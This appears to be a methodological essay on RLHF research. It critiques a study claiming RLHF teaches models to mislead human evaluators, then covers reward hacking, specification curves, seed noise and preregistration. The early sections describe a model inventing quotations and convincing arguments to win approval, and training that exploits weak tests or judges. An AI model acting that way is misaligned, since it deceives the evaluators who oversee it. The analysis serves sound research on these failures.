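Earlier studies had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by prompting a model to deceive or by using what Wen and colleagues call "brittle rewards designed to be hacked." Wen and colleagues described their own effect as an unintended result of a standard RLHF pipeline. If they are right, any developer who trains on human feedback might produce the same problem without noticing.

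### Questions about unseen stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and in the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They had planned to build on the study and had reproduced its training result, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. Then they noticed that their PPO models gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

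The SFT checkpoint that Wen and colleagues released had a similar problem, answering "B" 88.5% of the time. If the right answers are evenly split between A and B, such a model would be right only 61.5% of the time even if every "A" it gave were correct. Chandna and colleagues then read the training code and found two likely reasons.

The first is that the reward model did not receive the story. It received only the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, so an argument got the same score whether the story supported or contradicted it. The model could invent a plausible quotation without lowering its score. *ContextRL* (2026) suggests that this kind of omission can matter. In its experiments with models that handle images as well as text, reward models detected more wrong answers when they had more reference information.

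The second is that the policy also received very little of the story. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the extracts, it judged that about 86 to 88% of them did not contain enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge, since it answered 92 to 95% of the questions correctly from the full stories. But they asked it whether the extract settled the answer "unambiguously", so some of the extracts it rejected may still have contained useful clues.

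A model that answers 12% of the questions from the text and guesses the rest will be right $0.12 + 0.88 \times 0.5 = 56\%$ of the time. The original model started at about 52%, so even ideal training could have added only about four points, apart from any gains from partial clues or the wording of the options. This makes it much less surprising that RLHF raised approval without raising correctness.

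The control with the correct reward doesn't remove this problem, because a reward based on the known right answer doesn't depend on the story. The control shows that a perfect reward does less harm than a flawed one, but not whether the flaw that mattered was a human weakness or the missing text.

The original figures fit the missing-story explanation. If about half of the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in the acceptance of wrong answers would by itself have raised approval by 12 points. With the task-specific reward model, approval rose by only 6 points, so evaluators must also have accepted fewer right answers. A model that hasn't read the relevant part of a story has to invent support even for its right answers, and evaluators who have the story may notice. This is one possible reading, and the result with the general reward model is less clear.

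The programming task has milder problems. The code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected 30 to 35% of them, and limited the model's programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the second limit rewarded dense code, which is harder for people to check. In the LessWrong version, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programming.

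The programming result is therefore the more robust half of the study, but it is further from RLHF because the training used no human preferences or learned reward model. It shows that a model trained to pass two easy tests can produce wrong programs that people accept as correct when they rely on easy tests.

### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then retrained the reading model with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. The full story required a model that could handle longer inputs, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy give its reasoning before its answer and rewrote the prompts. The reward rose as before, but accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%.

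This shows that PPO against a preference-based reward model can improve reading accuracy when both models can see the text. It is weaker evidence about why the original model failed to improve, because several things changed at once. The new prompts describe a checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified ones. That directly discourages fabricated evidence, one of the main ways the original model misled people. A developer could sensibly add such a checker, but that is a different fix from restoring the story.

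The starting score is also somewhat suspect, because 49% is no better than guessing between two options, even though the model had the whole story. Chandna and colleagues attribute the low score to limited work on the SFT stage. Their training curve starts lower still, at 36%, and dips early while the model learns to finish its answers within the token limit. Some of the 23-point gain may therefore come from learning to give a readable answer, much as format explained part of the gains in the math papers. The team also tuned the learning rate and KL penalty by hand and reports no repeated seeds. Each run took about three days on eight A100 chips.

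To isolate the effect of the missing text, they ran one more experiment, which kept the new model and prompts but took the story away again:

| Model and prompts | Short extract for the policy, no story for the reward model | Full story for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer before argument | Accuracy slips from about 52% to 50% | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning before answer, new prompts | Accuracy stays near chance | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |

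The bottom row shows that the story matters a great deal for accuracy. The left column shows that missing text alone doesn't explain the original decline, because it did not return when the text was missing again. Unless the decline was noise, something about the new model or the new prompts must also have mattered. This contradicts the critique's summary, which describes the reward hacking as "entirely due to issues 1 and 2", the two kinds of missing text.

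However, the difference between the two cells on the left may not mean much. The human study used a sample of 250 questions, and at that size an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about three points. A two-point decline would be within one standard error.

The two groups also use different standards. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if the reward rises and accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues' claim requires only that people approve more answers while accuracy stays about the same. In the run with the story removed, the reward rose and accuracy stayed near chance, which is compatible with that claim. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether human evaluators would have found that run's wrong answers more convincing.

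### Whether the missing text was part of the design

Chandna and colleagues contacted Wen and colleagues before publishing, and the LessWrong version includes Wen and colleagues' reply. Wen and colleagues say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate weak supervision by people who don't have time to check a long document. They also say they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or deliberately rewarded deception. They stand by the word "unintended" but accept that people may disagree about what it covers.

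The argument about limited time is partly convincing. A story of 5,000 tokens has about 3,750 words, so an evaluator who reads 250 words a minute would read only a fifth of it in three minutes. Many real annotators also judge factual answers without looking anything up. But the evaluators in this study could search for a quoted passage, which the reward model could not do. Judges in the earlier study that supplied the human judgments also did not see the full story, but they had help, such as verified quotations.

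Weak supervision is a poor justification for cutting the text given to the policy model. In earlier experiments on supervising capable models, the difficulty is usually that the model has information its judge lacks. Here neither had seen most of the story. The model therefore had no way to detect that its answer was wrong, and it learned to defend guesses convincingly. That is a real problem, but it differs from learning to hide known errors and probably needs a different remedy. A developer could reduce it by giving the model the missing text.

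Wen and colleagues also argue that truncation is common in popular training software, including TRLX, the library they used. It is indeed easy to truncate text by accident. Oumi, another open library, cuts GRPO prompts longer than 512 tokens by default. But papers should still report common practices, as Huang and colleagues did with the truncation rule in their summarization pipeline. A reader who knew that the policy saw 482 tokens of a 5,000-token story would have interpreted the flat accuracy differently.

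Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned the missing information. This is nearly fair, but a table in the paper's appendix lists the inputs at each stage of training, and the story isn't among the reward model's inputs. The table doesn't list the story as an input to the policy either, although the code did give the policy an extract. A careful reader could easily have taken the table for shorthand, especially since the main text says that each example comes with a long passage.

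I think the dispute about intention matters less than it seems to. Researchers can build a flawed reward in good faith and still be surprised by the resulting behavior. Someone deciding whether to worry about RLHF needs to know how often ordinary training has the same flaws. Reward models that can't check facts are common in chat training, but most developers would try to avoid withholding nine-tenths of a document from a model that must answer questions about it.

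### Later evidence

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in deployed systems that learned from users' reactions. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in standard RLHF, where the feedback comes from annotators.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) provides evidence of the general danger in a setting where the judge was not missing any text. The experiment trained a Gemini model on math problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. A math problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so the judge lacked ability but not information. The reward kept rising during training, while accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then fell. Because the experiment used math problems and an AI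 judge, it is evidence about how reward hacking arises, not about how easily people are misled.

Accuracy held up better when a second copy of the model criticized each solution before the judge decided. This depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the judge sided with them almost every time, apparently because it favored length. Researchers who replicated the experiment without the word limit could easily conclude that the method fails.

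The closest later test on programming gave a more reassuring result. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5B coding model on 250 short problems, with five seeds for each of two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about a hundred newer tests per problem. The original tests did reward wrong programs. In an audit of programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones, about 48% contained real errors. But the share of such programs didn't grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of errors. On new problems, the models trained with the two rewards differed by only 0.2 points.

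Zhang's experiment suggests that training a model with weak tests doesn't automatically lead it to exploit them. It doesn't refute Wen and colleagues' programming result, because Zhang's models were much smaller, the problems were easier and no people judged the programs. Exploitation might appear with larger models or longer training.

Other researchers still cite the original study as a demonstration. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which argues that RLHF can make models indifferent to truth, lists it among examples of reward hacking in language models. Kenton and colleagues cite it for the finding that RLHF can encourage convincing but false answers, without mentioning the critique. Such citations add no evidence for a result, though they can make it look better established.

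The original study is stronger evidence for some claims than for others. One claim is that RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing even when the policy and the reward model have all the relevant information. Suppose the reported result would have a probability of 0.8 if this were true. A reader who trusted the setup might have given the result a probability of 0.1 if the claim were false, for an evidential weight of 8 (0.8 divided by 0.1). But the reward model could judge only how an argument sounded, which makes the result likely even if the claim is false. If learning this leads the reader to raise the 0.1 to 0.6, the weight drops to 1.3. These probabilities are guesses, but the weight would drop under any reasonable guesses.

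The study is still fairly strong evidence for a narrower claim, that training against a judge who can't check the facts can make wrong answers more convincing to people. But Wen and colleagues describe only one trained model per setting, and training with another random seed might have produced a larger or smaller effect.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the human study with the full stories. The original evaluations took 150 hours, and one of Chandna and colleagues' training runs took about 580 GPU-hours. On a modest budget, a team could run PPO once with the stories available in training and once without, then show evaluators answers from before and after each run.

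## What a specification-curve report of an RLHF result would contain

When Chandna and colleagues repaired the reading experiment, they changed several things at once, so readers can't tell how much each change contributed. A specification curve would vary such choices systematically and report every result. Its inventors designed it for data that already exist, so RLHF researchers need to adapt it.

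### The method on fixed data

Simonsohn and colleagues described the method in a 2015 working paper and published it as *Specification curve analysis* in 2020. Researchers list the reasonable specifications, plot the sorted estimates, and test whether the whole curve is compatible with no effect.

To list the specifications, analysts write down the reasonable options for each decision and combine them. For the first fertility experiment, Steegen et al. had five decisions with 5, 2, 3, 3 and 2 options, which gives 180 combinations. They dropped 60 inconsistent ones, such as those that used the cycle length a woman reported in one step and a computed length in another. Simonsohn et al. also drop near-duplicates, such as taking the logarithm of $x + 1$ and of $x + 1.1$. If too many specifications remain, they suggest using a random sample of a few thousand.

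The test has to account for the correlation between the specifications' estimates, which all come from the same data. In the hurricane example, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffle the names among the storms, which breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data intact. They re-estimate all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data, repeat this many times, and check how often chance produces a curve as extreme as the real one. The test keeps its false-positive rate even if some of the regressions rest on wrong assumptions, as long as any storm could have received any name.

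*Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (2022) argues that the joint test can lead to invalid conclusions, and recommends keeping the plot to explore sensitivity. In survey data, leaving out an important control can bias many specifications in the same direction. This problem mostly disappears in a training experiment, because the researchers decide which method each run uses.

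The economics paper *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) is a good model for reporting a curve. Of its 200 estimates, 198 are negative, with a median of −0.533 and a range from −1.513 to 0.097. The estimate the researchers had declared primary is at the 62nd percentile, so readers can see that it was fairly typical. The paper deliberately omits a count of estimates with p < 0.05, because the specifications overlap too much for the count to mean anything.

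The plot becomes hard to read as the number of choices grows. *IPMAN* (2026) finds that readers can barely match estimates to choices with 144 specifications, let alone 1,728. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) uses a simpler plot that shows each estimate as a ratio to the published one and marks only the three choices that most often overturned the result.

### When every point is a training run

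Rerunning a regression on the same data gives the same answer, but repeating a training run with a new seed does not. Suppose method A truly beats DPO by 3 points at each of 32 settings, and each model's score has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. With one run per method at each setting, the measured gaps have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the sorted curve would typically run from about −3 to +9. A would appear to help a great deal in some settings and do harm in others, even though its true advantage is the same in all of them.

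In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks fine-tuning models to reason in Greek and comparing training recipes before checking how much the seed mattered. When they retrained one configuration and changed only the seed, three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They report that one extra run invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. Because they compared recipes by accuracy on math, commonsense and logic questions, this is evidence about training noise, not alignment.

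With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest difference, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. These numbers are uncertain because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of seeds needed for the smaller difference could be from 11 to about 1,600. The noise also depends on the measure. Across the same three seeds, the typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A team that studies helpfulness therefore has to measure the noise in its own helpfulness score.

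One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's accuracy effects did survive. It concerned a second phase of training and was 6.9 points, smaller than the gap between the best and worst seeds, but they estimated it from 15 separately trained models instead of a single pair (p = 0.0008). In a specification curve, runs that differ in other settings can likewise contribute to one comparison.

Settings can also interact, as learning rate and β do in DPO, so a team that varies one setting at a time around a default may miss combinations that change the result.

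Any equivalent of the shuffling test for training would take a lot of compute. A team could shuffle the preference labels and retrain, but a thousand shuffles of a ten-point curve would take 10,000 pairs of runs. This would also test whether the model learned anything from the preferences, which is a different question.

To compare two methods, the team can instead swap the methods' names at random. If A and DPO were interchangeable, a gap of −4 would be as likely as one of +4, so a program can repeatedly flip the signs of the gaps at random, recompute the average, and count how often the new average is at least as large as the real one. All the estimates from one pair of models have to flip together, because two judges' scores of the same answers aren't independent.

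### Predicting the runs nobody did

Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, brought multiverse analysis to machine learning. To save computing, they train models at a sample of settings and predict the results at the others with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar results and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. They proceed as follows:

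1. Train at an initial set of points spread evenly over the search space.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to the results.
3. Train next at the points that should most reduce the total uncertainty over the whole space.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the evidence is clear enough.

Ordinary tuning differs in step 3, where it picks points that might score highest. Bell and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small medical classifier, with 23 further trials each. Tuning suggested a single good region, but exploration showed that this region was part of a long plateau, along which one setting could take any value if the other changed with it.

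Bell and colleagues then revisited a dispute over whether Adam or an older optimizer, SGD with momentum, trains better image classifiers. Earlier critics had shown that SGD's advantage vanished when they tuned Adam's epsilon. One such setting can refute the claim that SGD always does better, but it doesn't show which optimizer usually does better. Bell and colleagues used 96 points to map how the difference in accuracy varied with learning rate and epsilon. SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates, and Adam did better at low ones. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation and epsilon for almost none.

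Bell and colleagues' second case is less convincing. They examine whether large batches make image classifiers generalize worse, and conclude that batch size and learning rate matter jointly. Their Bayes factor of 0.58 is very weak evidence for this, since it favors a model with an interaction over one without it by only 1.7 to 1. The contour plots show the pattern more clearly. The analysis also leaves out 124 of the 224 trials because they failed to converge or didn't fit the training data closely enough, so it describes only settings at which training succeeded.

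The whole project took 1,138 GPU-hours. Bell and colleagues trained one model per point and assumed equal noise everywhere. That assumption would be risky for RLHF, where Huang and colleagues ran a 1B model four times with identical settings and two of the runs collapsed. A smooth surface fitted to a mixture of good and collapsed runs may describe neither group. Bell and colleagues suggest modeling the noise separately, so that a program can choose between repeating an old setting and trying a new one.

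### A design for "method A beats DPO on helpfulness"

Some papers on DPO variants already report a small set of alternatives. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested two versions of its method at three learning rates and two training lengths, and 11 of the 12 configurations had a positive reward difference. The design below varies more kinds of choice. Method A and all its results are invented for illustration, but the computing costs come from published runs.

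Suppose A is a new loss for preference pairs whose β has the same units as DPO's. The team trains Qwen3 4B on UltraFeedback with each method. It measures helpfulness by how often each model's answers beat the SFT model's on a fixed set of chat prompts. The effect is A's win rate minus DPO's, in percentage points.

| Factor | Options | New training needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷, 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
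| β | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 | Yes |
| Normalization | Total or per-token log-probability in the loss | Yes |
| Library | Two libraries with separate training code | Yes |
| Judge | Two language models from different developers | No |
| Length control | Raw or length-controlled win rate | No |

An option is defensible if the team could have justified it before seeing any results, by citing earlier studies, a library's documentation or a pilot run. The learning rates, for instance, run from a value inside Pan and colleagues' search range to the best value that Mahadik and colleagues found on this dataset. A library version with a known gradient fault isn't defensible.

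Each option must also test the same claim. Nettle's textbook chapter *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy* excludes analyses that change the question. Training on other preference data would test whether A's advantage carries over to new data, so it belongs in a separate curve. The options must also be compatible with each other. If answers have about 200 tokens, the per-token loss needs β values about 200 times as large, so its options become 2, 6 and 20.

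The full grid has 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 specifications, but only the first four factors require separate training runs. They make 36 configurations, and each trained model can be scored in all four combinations of judge and length control. With two methods and four seeds, this takes 36 × 2 × 4 = 288 training runs.

A fractional design cuts this to a third. The team first keeps only the low and high values of learning rate and β, which leaves 16 configurations, and runs a balanced half of them. To choose the half, code the options of each factor as −1 and +1, and let the library's code be the product of the other three. Four more configurations cover the middle of the range:

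| Learning rate | β | Log-probability | Library | A minus DPO (points, invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Total | 1 | 6.1 |
| Low | Low | Per token | 2 | 4.9 |
| Low | High | Total | 2 | 7.4 |
| Low | High | Per token | 1 | 5.6 |
| High | Low | Total | 2 | 0.8 |
| High | Low | Per token | 1 | −1.1 |
| High | High | Total | 1 | 1.9 |
| High | High | Per token | 2 | 0.4 |
| Middle | Middle | Total | 1 | 3.0 |
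| Middle | Middle | Total | 2 | 3.6 |
| Middle | Middle | Per token | 1 | 2.2 |
| Middle | Middle | Per token | 2 | 2.4 |

Each gap is averaged over four seeds per method and the four ways of scoring. A's average lead is 6.0 points at the low learning rate and 0.5 at the high one. The other three factors are balanced between those two groups of rows, so their separate effects cancel out. The same eight rows also give the effects of β, normalization and library, each from a different split into two groups of four.

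If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, each gap has a standard error of 1.4 and each of these effects has a standard error of 1.0. The 5.5-point effect of the learning rate is therefore clear. Normalization changes the lead by 1.6 points, which could be noise, and β and the library change it by less.

This saving means that the first eight rows cannot separate the interaction between learning rate and β from the interaction between normalization and library. Both are plausible here, because the effect of whitening in PPO depended on how the surrounding program handled padding, so the common engineering practice of dismissing one as implausible would be unjustified. The four middle rows help to separate them by varying normalization and library while learning rate and β stay fixed. They also show whether A's lead has a peak or a dip between the extremes. A's lead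 averages 2.8 points in these rows, close to the 3.25 in the other eight.

### What to report, and what it costs

The full curve would show 48 points, four for each configuration. Alongside it, a report should give:

- the median gap (2.7 points), the range (−1.1 to 7.4) and the number of positive gaps (11 of 12);
- the position on the curve of the specification that the team had declared its main one;
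- the spread that remains after subtracting seed noise, here $\sqrt{2.5^2 - 1.4^2}$, or about 2.1 points;
- the effect of each factor with its standard error;
- the result of the sign-flipping test, here 8 of 4,096 possible patterns, for p = 0.002;
- the separate scores of A and DPO in every run, including failed ones.

The low p-value is evidence against A and DPO being interchangeable, but it doesn't mean that A is better at every setting. A's lead could shrink at the high learning rate because DPO improves or because A gets worse, and the separate scores show which happened. If DPO at the high rate matches A at the low rate, A has mainly made a poorly chosen learning rate less harmful. A paper that included only the third row would instead report a gain of 7.4 points.

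Most readers won't study 48 points, but a few may be enough. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people an AI agent's analyses of a data question. Those who saw only one extreme result shifted their views too far toward it, and participants rarely thought of specific alternatives themselves. They relied on the extreme result less when they also saw other analyses, though showing nine helped little more than showing three. An abstract could therefore give the lowest, median and highest gaps.

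Mahadik and colleagues used 72 H100-hours to train nine 4B models on UltraFeedback, or 8 hours per run. On Dolci, a run at the same size took about 99. Assuming that A costs as much as DPO:

| Plan | Training runs | H100-hours on UltraFeedback | H100-hours on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration, one seed per method | 2 | 16 | 199 |
| Reduced design, four seeds | 96 | 768 | about 9,500 |
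| Full grid, four seeds | 288 | 2,304 | about 28,600 |

At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour, the reduced design would cost about $1,900 on UltraFeedback and $24,000 on Dolci, excluding evaluation. Evaluation took Mahadik and colleagues about 12 hours per 4B model on UltraFeedback, but that covered eleven benchmarks, two judges and around ten checkpoints. Testing only the final models might take a tenth as long per model, or about 120 hours for all 96.

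If a team instead spent all 96 runs on a single configuration, it would estimate A's lead there with a standard error of 0.4 points but learn nothing about other settings. The reduced design estimates the average lead over its 12 configurations just as precisely. More runs don't remove the error from the choice of test prompts, though, because all the models answer the same prompts.

The first eight runs should be DPO runs at the middle settings that differ only in seed. They take 64 hours and place the true standard deviation between about 0.7 and 2 times the estimate. If the standard deviation were 4.4 points, as in the Greek study, instead of 2, the standard errors above would more than double. The team would then know before the main experiment that it needed more seeds or fewer factors.

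### Letting agents look for the choices

A list of six factors is limited to what one team thought of. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used AI agents to search more widely. They gave the agents survey data and asked them whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Some agents' instructions described a favorable view of immigration, some an unfavorable view, and some neither. A program logged every specification the agents tried.

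Of more than 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed quality control and a review by other agents. About 71% of these gave a negative effect and the rest a positive one. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Using the number of immigrants already in a country cut the odds of a positive effect by 89%, while using new arrivals multiplied them by 5.3. Mapping all the specifications cost about $100.

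Miao and colleagues also propose an m-value, which is roughly the share of these analyses with a result at least as extreme as a published one. They found that 13.5% of the analyses human teams had reported on the same question fell in the most extreme 5%, and they take this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that agents seldom try some of the analyses that people prefer, since about a fifth of the human specifications used methods that the agents never tried. An m-value also requires many analyses, because with 12 configurations it can't fall below 2/12, or about 0.17.

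Each of the agents' specifications cost 1.6 cents, while an 8-hour DPO run costs about $20 at the price above, roughly 1,250 times as much. Agents can therefore cheaply explore the choices that come after RLHF training, such as judges, prompts, length corrections and ways of averaging benchmarks, but not the training choices.

AI agents can still help find the training choices. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents received one human team's documented analysis of red cards in soccer. Their estimates clustered around the original, and the variation came from decisions the report left open. Researchers could try the same with an RLHF paper by asking several agents to write the training code from its methods section. Every difference between the programs would point to a missing detail, and nobody would have to train a model to find it.

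A fixed list of categories can miss such details, and probably no one's list would have included the shared padding token from the SFT stage. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) extracts decisions from the analysis code, including those that the accompanying text doesn't mention. It cites an earlier study in which about a third of 1,120 choices made by AI analysts fell outside the preset categories.

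### Should the baseline be at its best?

Many engineers would object that nobody picks a learning rate at random. They would say that tuning is part of using a method, so a fair comparison would test A and DPO at their best. On this view, no user needs to know the median result over a grid.

The objection is right about learning rate and β, but it doesn't apply to the judge, the length correction or the library's faults. Nobody should tune a judge until the method wins. So even an engineer who cares only about peak performance needs a specification curve over the choices that aren't part of the method.

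For the choices that are tuned, each specification can be a tuning procedure, with its search range, number of runs and the score used to pick the winner. The 12 configurations above amount to a small search for each method. The team could use one judge to choose each method's best setting, retrain both methods at those settings with eight new seeds each, and compare them using the other judge. This takes 16 more runs, or 128 hours on UltraFeedback. In the invented example, A might lead by 2.7 points at the median but have no lead after tuning, and both results would be useful to someone choosing a method.

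This reply has limits because a different search range could produce a different winner, and most teams can't afford to repeat the whole procedure for several ranges. Finding peak performance also takes many runs. Bell and colleagues accept that optimization is appropriate near deployment but argue that researchers often start it too early, before they understand how a method behaves.

### Padding the curve

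A team can also manipulate a curve using only genuine results, by choosing which specifications to include. Suppose A's supporters add 12 configurations with a learning rate so high that DPO collapses and A leads by 30 points. The median lead rises from 2.7 to 18.7 points. If critics instead add 12 configurations with a learning rate so low that neither model changes, the median lead falls to zero.

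In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) ask when options are arbitrary and when one is better justified than the others. Steegen et al. would include every plausible option, not just the most plausible, but they agree that variation is uninformative where one choice is clearly right. The rule that an option must have support that predates the results would exclude both sets of extra runs. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) goes further and lets outside raters decide which options to include.

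Neither remedy is complete, because raters from the same field share its habits, and common search ranges for DPO would have excluded some of the best settings in Mahadik and colleagues' grid. A share such as 11 of 12 also depends on how many options of each kind the team included, so it is not a probability. Publishing the score of every run is again the practical safeguard, since it lets critics leave out the disputed runs. If two teams still disagree, they can at least see whether the cause is their lists or the results each emphasized.

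### When models are too large

The hardest objection is the compute required, although model size matters less than one might expect. A 14B run on UltraFeedback took about 18 H100-hours, far less than a 4B run on the larger Dolci dataset. The 96 runs of the reduced design would therefore take about 1,760 H100-hours at 14B. PPO would require much more compute. One of Chandna and colleagues' runs took 580 GPU-hours, so 96 would take almost 56,000.

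Bell and colleagues reply that laboratories already do much of this computing through trial and error, and that money spent on results that don't hold up is wasted anyway. The first point is a reason to publish existing runs. But those runs cluster around settings that looked promising and usually favor the new method, so they don't form a balanced design.

Developers can test settings on a smaller model instead, but the ranking may change with model size. In Mahadik and colleagues' study, settings ranked in nearly opposite orders on small and large models. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested DPO settings on a 0.6B model to save time and energy, compared the best two at 8B, and used the winner for all its final models. The check at 8B was sensible, but it covered only the two settings that had done best on the small model. Short runs on the target model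 are a better guide, although a method that learns slowly might look worse early on than it would at the end.

A team that can afford only one training run of a very large model can still publish the part of the curve that needs no further training, by evaluating the model with several judges, prompts and length corrections. This would support a claim about that model, but not a claim that the method would work as well for another team.

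## What preregistration of an RLHF study would have to fix in advance

A specification curve shows how much a result depends on researchers' choices, but the researchers still choose which specifications to include, possibly after seeing some of the results. Preregistration commits them to those choices beforehand. It can also make a single result more informative. In the example from the first section, not knowing whether a reported run was the best of ten cut its evidential weight from 7.5 to 2.6. A public plan that named only that run in advance would restore the weight to 7.5.

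### A template for testing finished models

Vaccaro offers a preregistration template for experiments on models that already exist. She simulated anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates toward it, under 2,430 specifications. These combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. On her index, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all show humanlike anchoring, and the selection would look like a robustness check.

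The range somewhat overstates the problem, because a difference in anchoring between two models may be a real finding and not an accident of analysis. But a reader who hears about only three of the nine models will still get the wrong idea.

Vaccaro asks researchers to record the following before they collect data:

- the exact model version, sampling settings, token limits and date of access, since a provider can change a model without renaming it;
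- the full text of every prompt, including the judge's, and a procedure for cases where the judge refuses or judges disagree;
- the pilot history, meaning how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypotheses;
- the outcome, test and threshold for each confirmatory analysis, with everything else labeled exploratory;
- the rules for excluding malformed or refused answers;
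- every model, prompt and setting in any robustness check, with a promise to report them all.

Researchers can still adapt the study if they write down the rule for doing so first. In one of her examples, they switch to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

### What training adds

This template covers the evaluation half of an RLHF study. The training half needs more, starting with tuning. A team can register how it will search for the best learning rate before it knows the value, as *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests. The team would state the range for each setting, the number of runs for each method, the score used to pick the winner, and what it will do if the winner lies at the edge of the range, as it often did in the DPO studies above.

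The preregistration would also have to define "equal tuning". If a GRPO run took 40 GPU-hours and a DPO run took 8, a budget of 360 GPU-hours would allow 9 GRPO runs or 45 DPO runs. Equal compute would favor DPO and equal numbers of runs would favor GRPO, so a team that chose the definition afterward could pick the one that favored its preferred method.

The choice of checkpoint can also create a gain. Lambert puts the standard deviation from evaluation noise on AlpacaEval at 1.24 points. With that much noise, picking the highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints adds about 1.9 points on average. A team can avoid this by always using the last checkpoint, or by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting results on another.

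A preregistration needs a rule for collapsed runs because including or excluding them can reverse a conclusion. Suppose eight DPO runs each win about 60% of comparisons with the SFT model. Seven of eight GRPO runs win about 65%, and the eighth collapses and wins 15%.

| Rule for the collapsed run | GRPO's lead over DPO (points) |
|---|---|
| Average all eight runs | −1.25 |
| Drop it, or replace it with a successful new run | about +5 |
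| Compare medians | about +5 |

A rank test would even favor GRPO, with p = 0.01, if all seven good runs beat every DPO run. Each rule is defensible, depending on whether readers could discard a failed model. A team should therefore define collapse in advance, preferably without using the main outcome, and report how often it happened.

The plan also has to specify the library versions and the formulas for normalization and clipping, since the name of an algorithm doesn't determine them. Maziarz recounts in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that philosophers and psychologists have described an ideal plan as one that covers every step and allows only one reading of each. A training team can come closer to this ideal than a psychologist can, because it can attach its program. The written plan can then focus on the choices that readers will want to check.

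An RLHF study has to be preregistered more than once, because the team needs information from tuning to plan the main experiment. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues propose a two-part plan in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023). Before training, researchers state the question, data, metrics and baselines. After choosing a model but before testing it, they record its settings and seeds, any changes to the original plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data. For RLHF, the second part would come after tuning and before the final training runs.

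### A short plan for one comparison

The following plan is invented, but a real one could have the same form:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | GRPO produces more helpful answers than DPO from the same SFT version of Qwen3 4B |
| Primary outcome | Length-controlled win rate against the SFT model on 1,000 unused chat prompts, scored by judge B (version and prompt attached) |
| Pilot history | 11 GRPO runs with different settings; 5 DPO runs that differed only in seed, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points |
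| Tuning | Nine runs per method, covering three learning rates and three values of β (ranges attached); if the best value is at an edge, three more runs beyond it |
| Choice of settings | Highest win rate on 300 separate prompts, scored by judge A |
| GRPO formulas | Advantage $A_i = r_i - \bar r$, without division by $s$; token losses summed and divided by a constant; two updates per batch, with ratios clipped to 0.8–1.2 |
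| Software | Code version and a saved copy of the full software environment |
| Final runs | Eight new seeds per method, or 16 if the pilot standard deviation exceeds 2 points |
| Checkpoint | The last one, after a fixed number of steps |
| Collapsed runs | KL from the SFT model above 40; kept in the average, counted separately and never replaced |
| Restarts | Only after hardware failures, with the same seed |
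| Test | Difference in average win rate, with a permutation test at p < 0.05 |
| Exploratory | Harmlessness, judge A's scores on the final prompts, results without length control |

After tuning, the team would add a dated entry with the chosen settings and confirm that it had not used the 1,000 final prompts.

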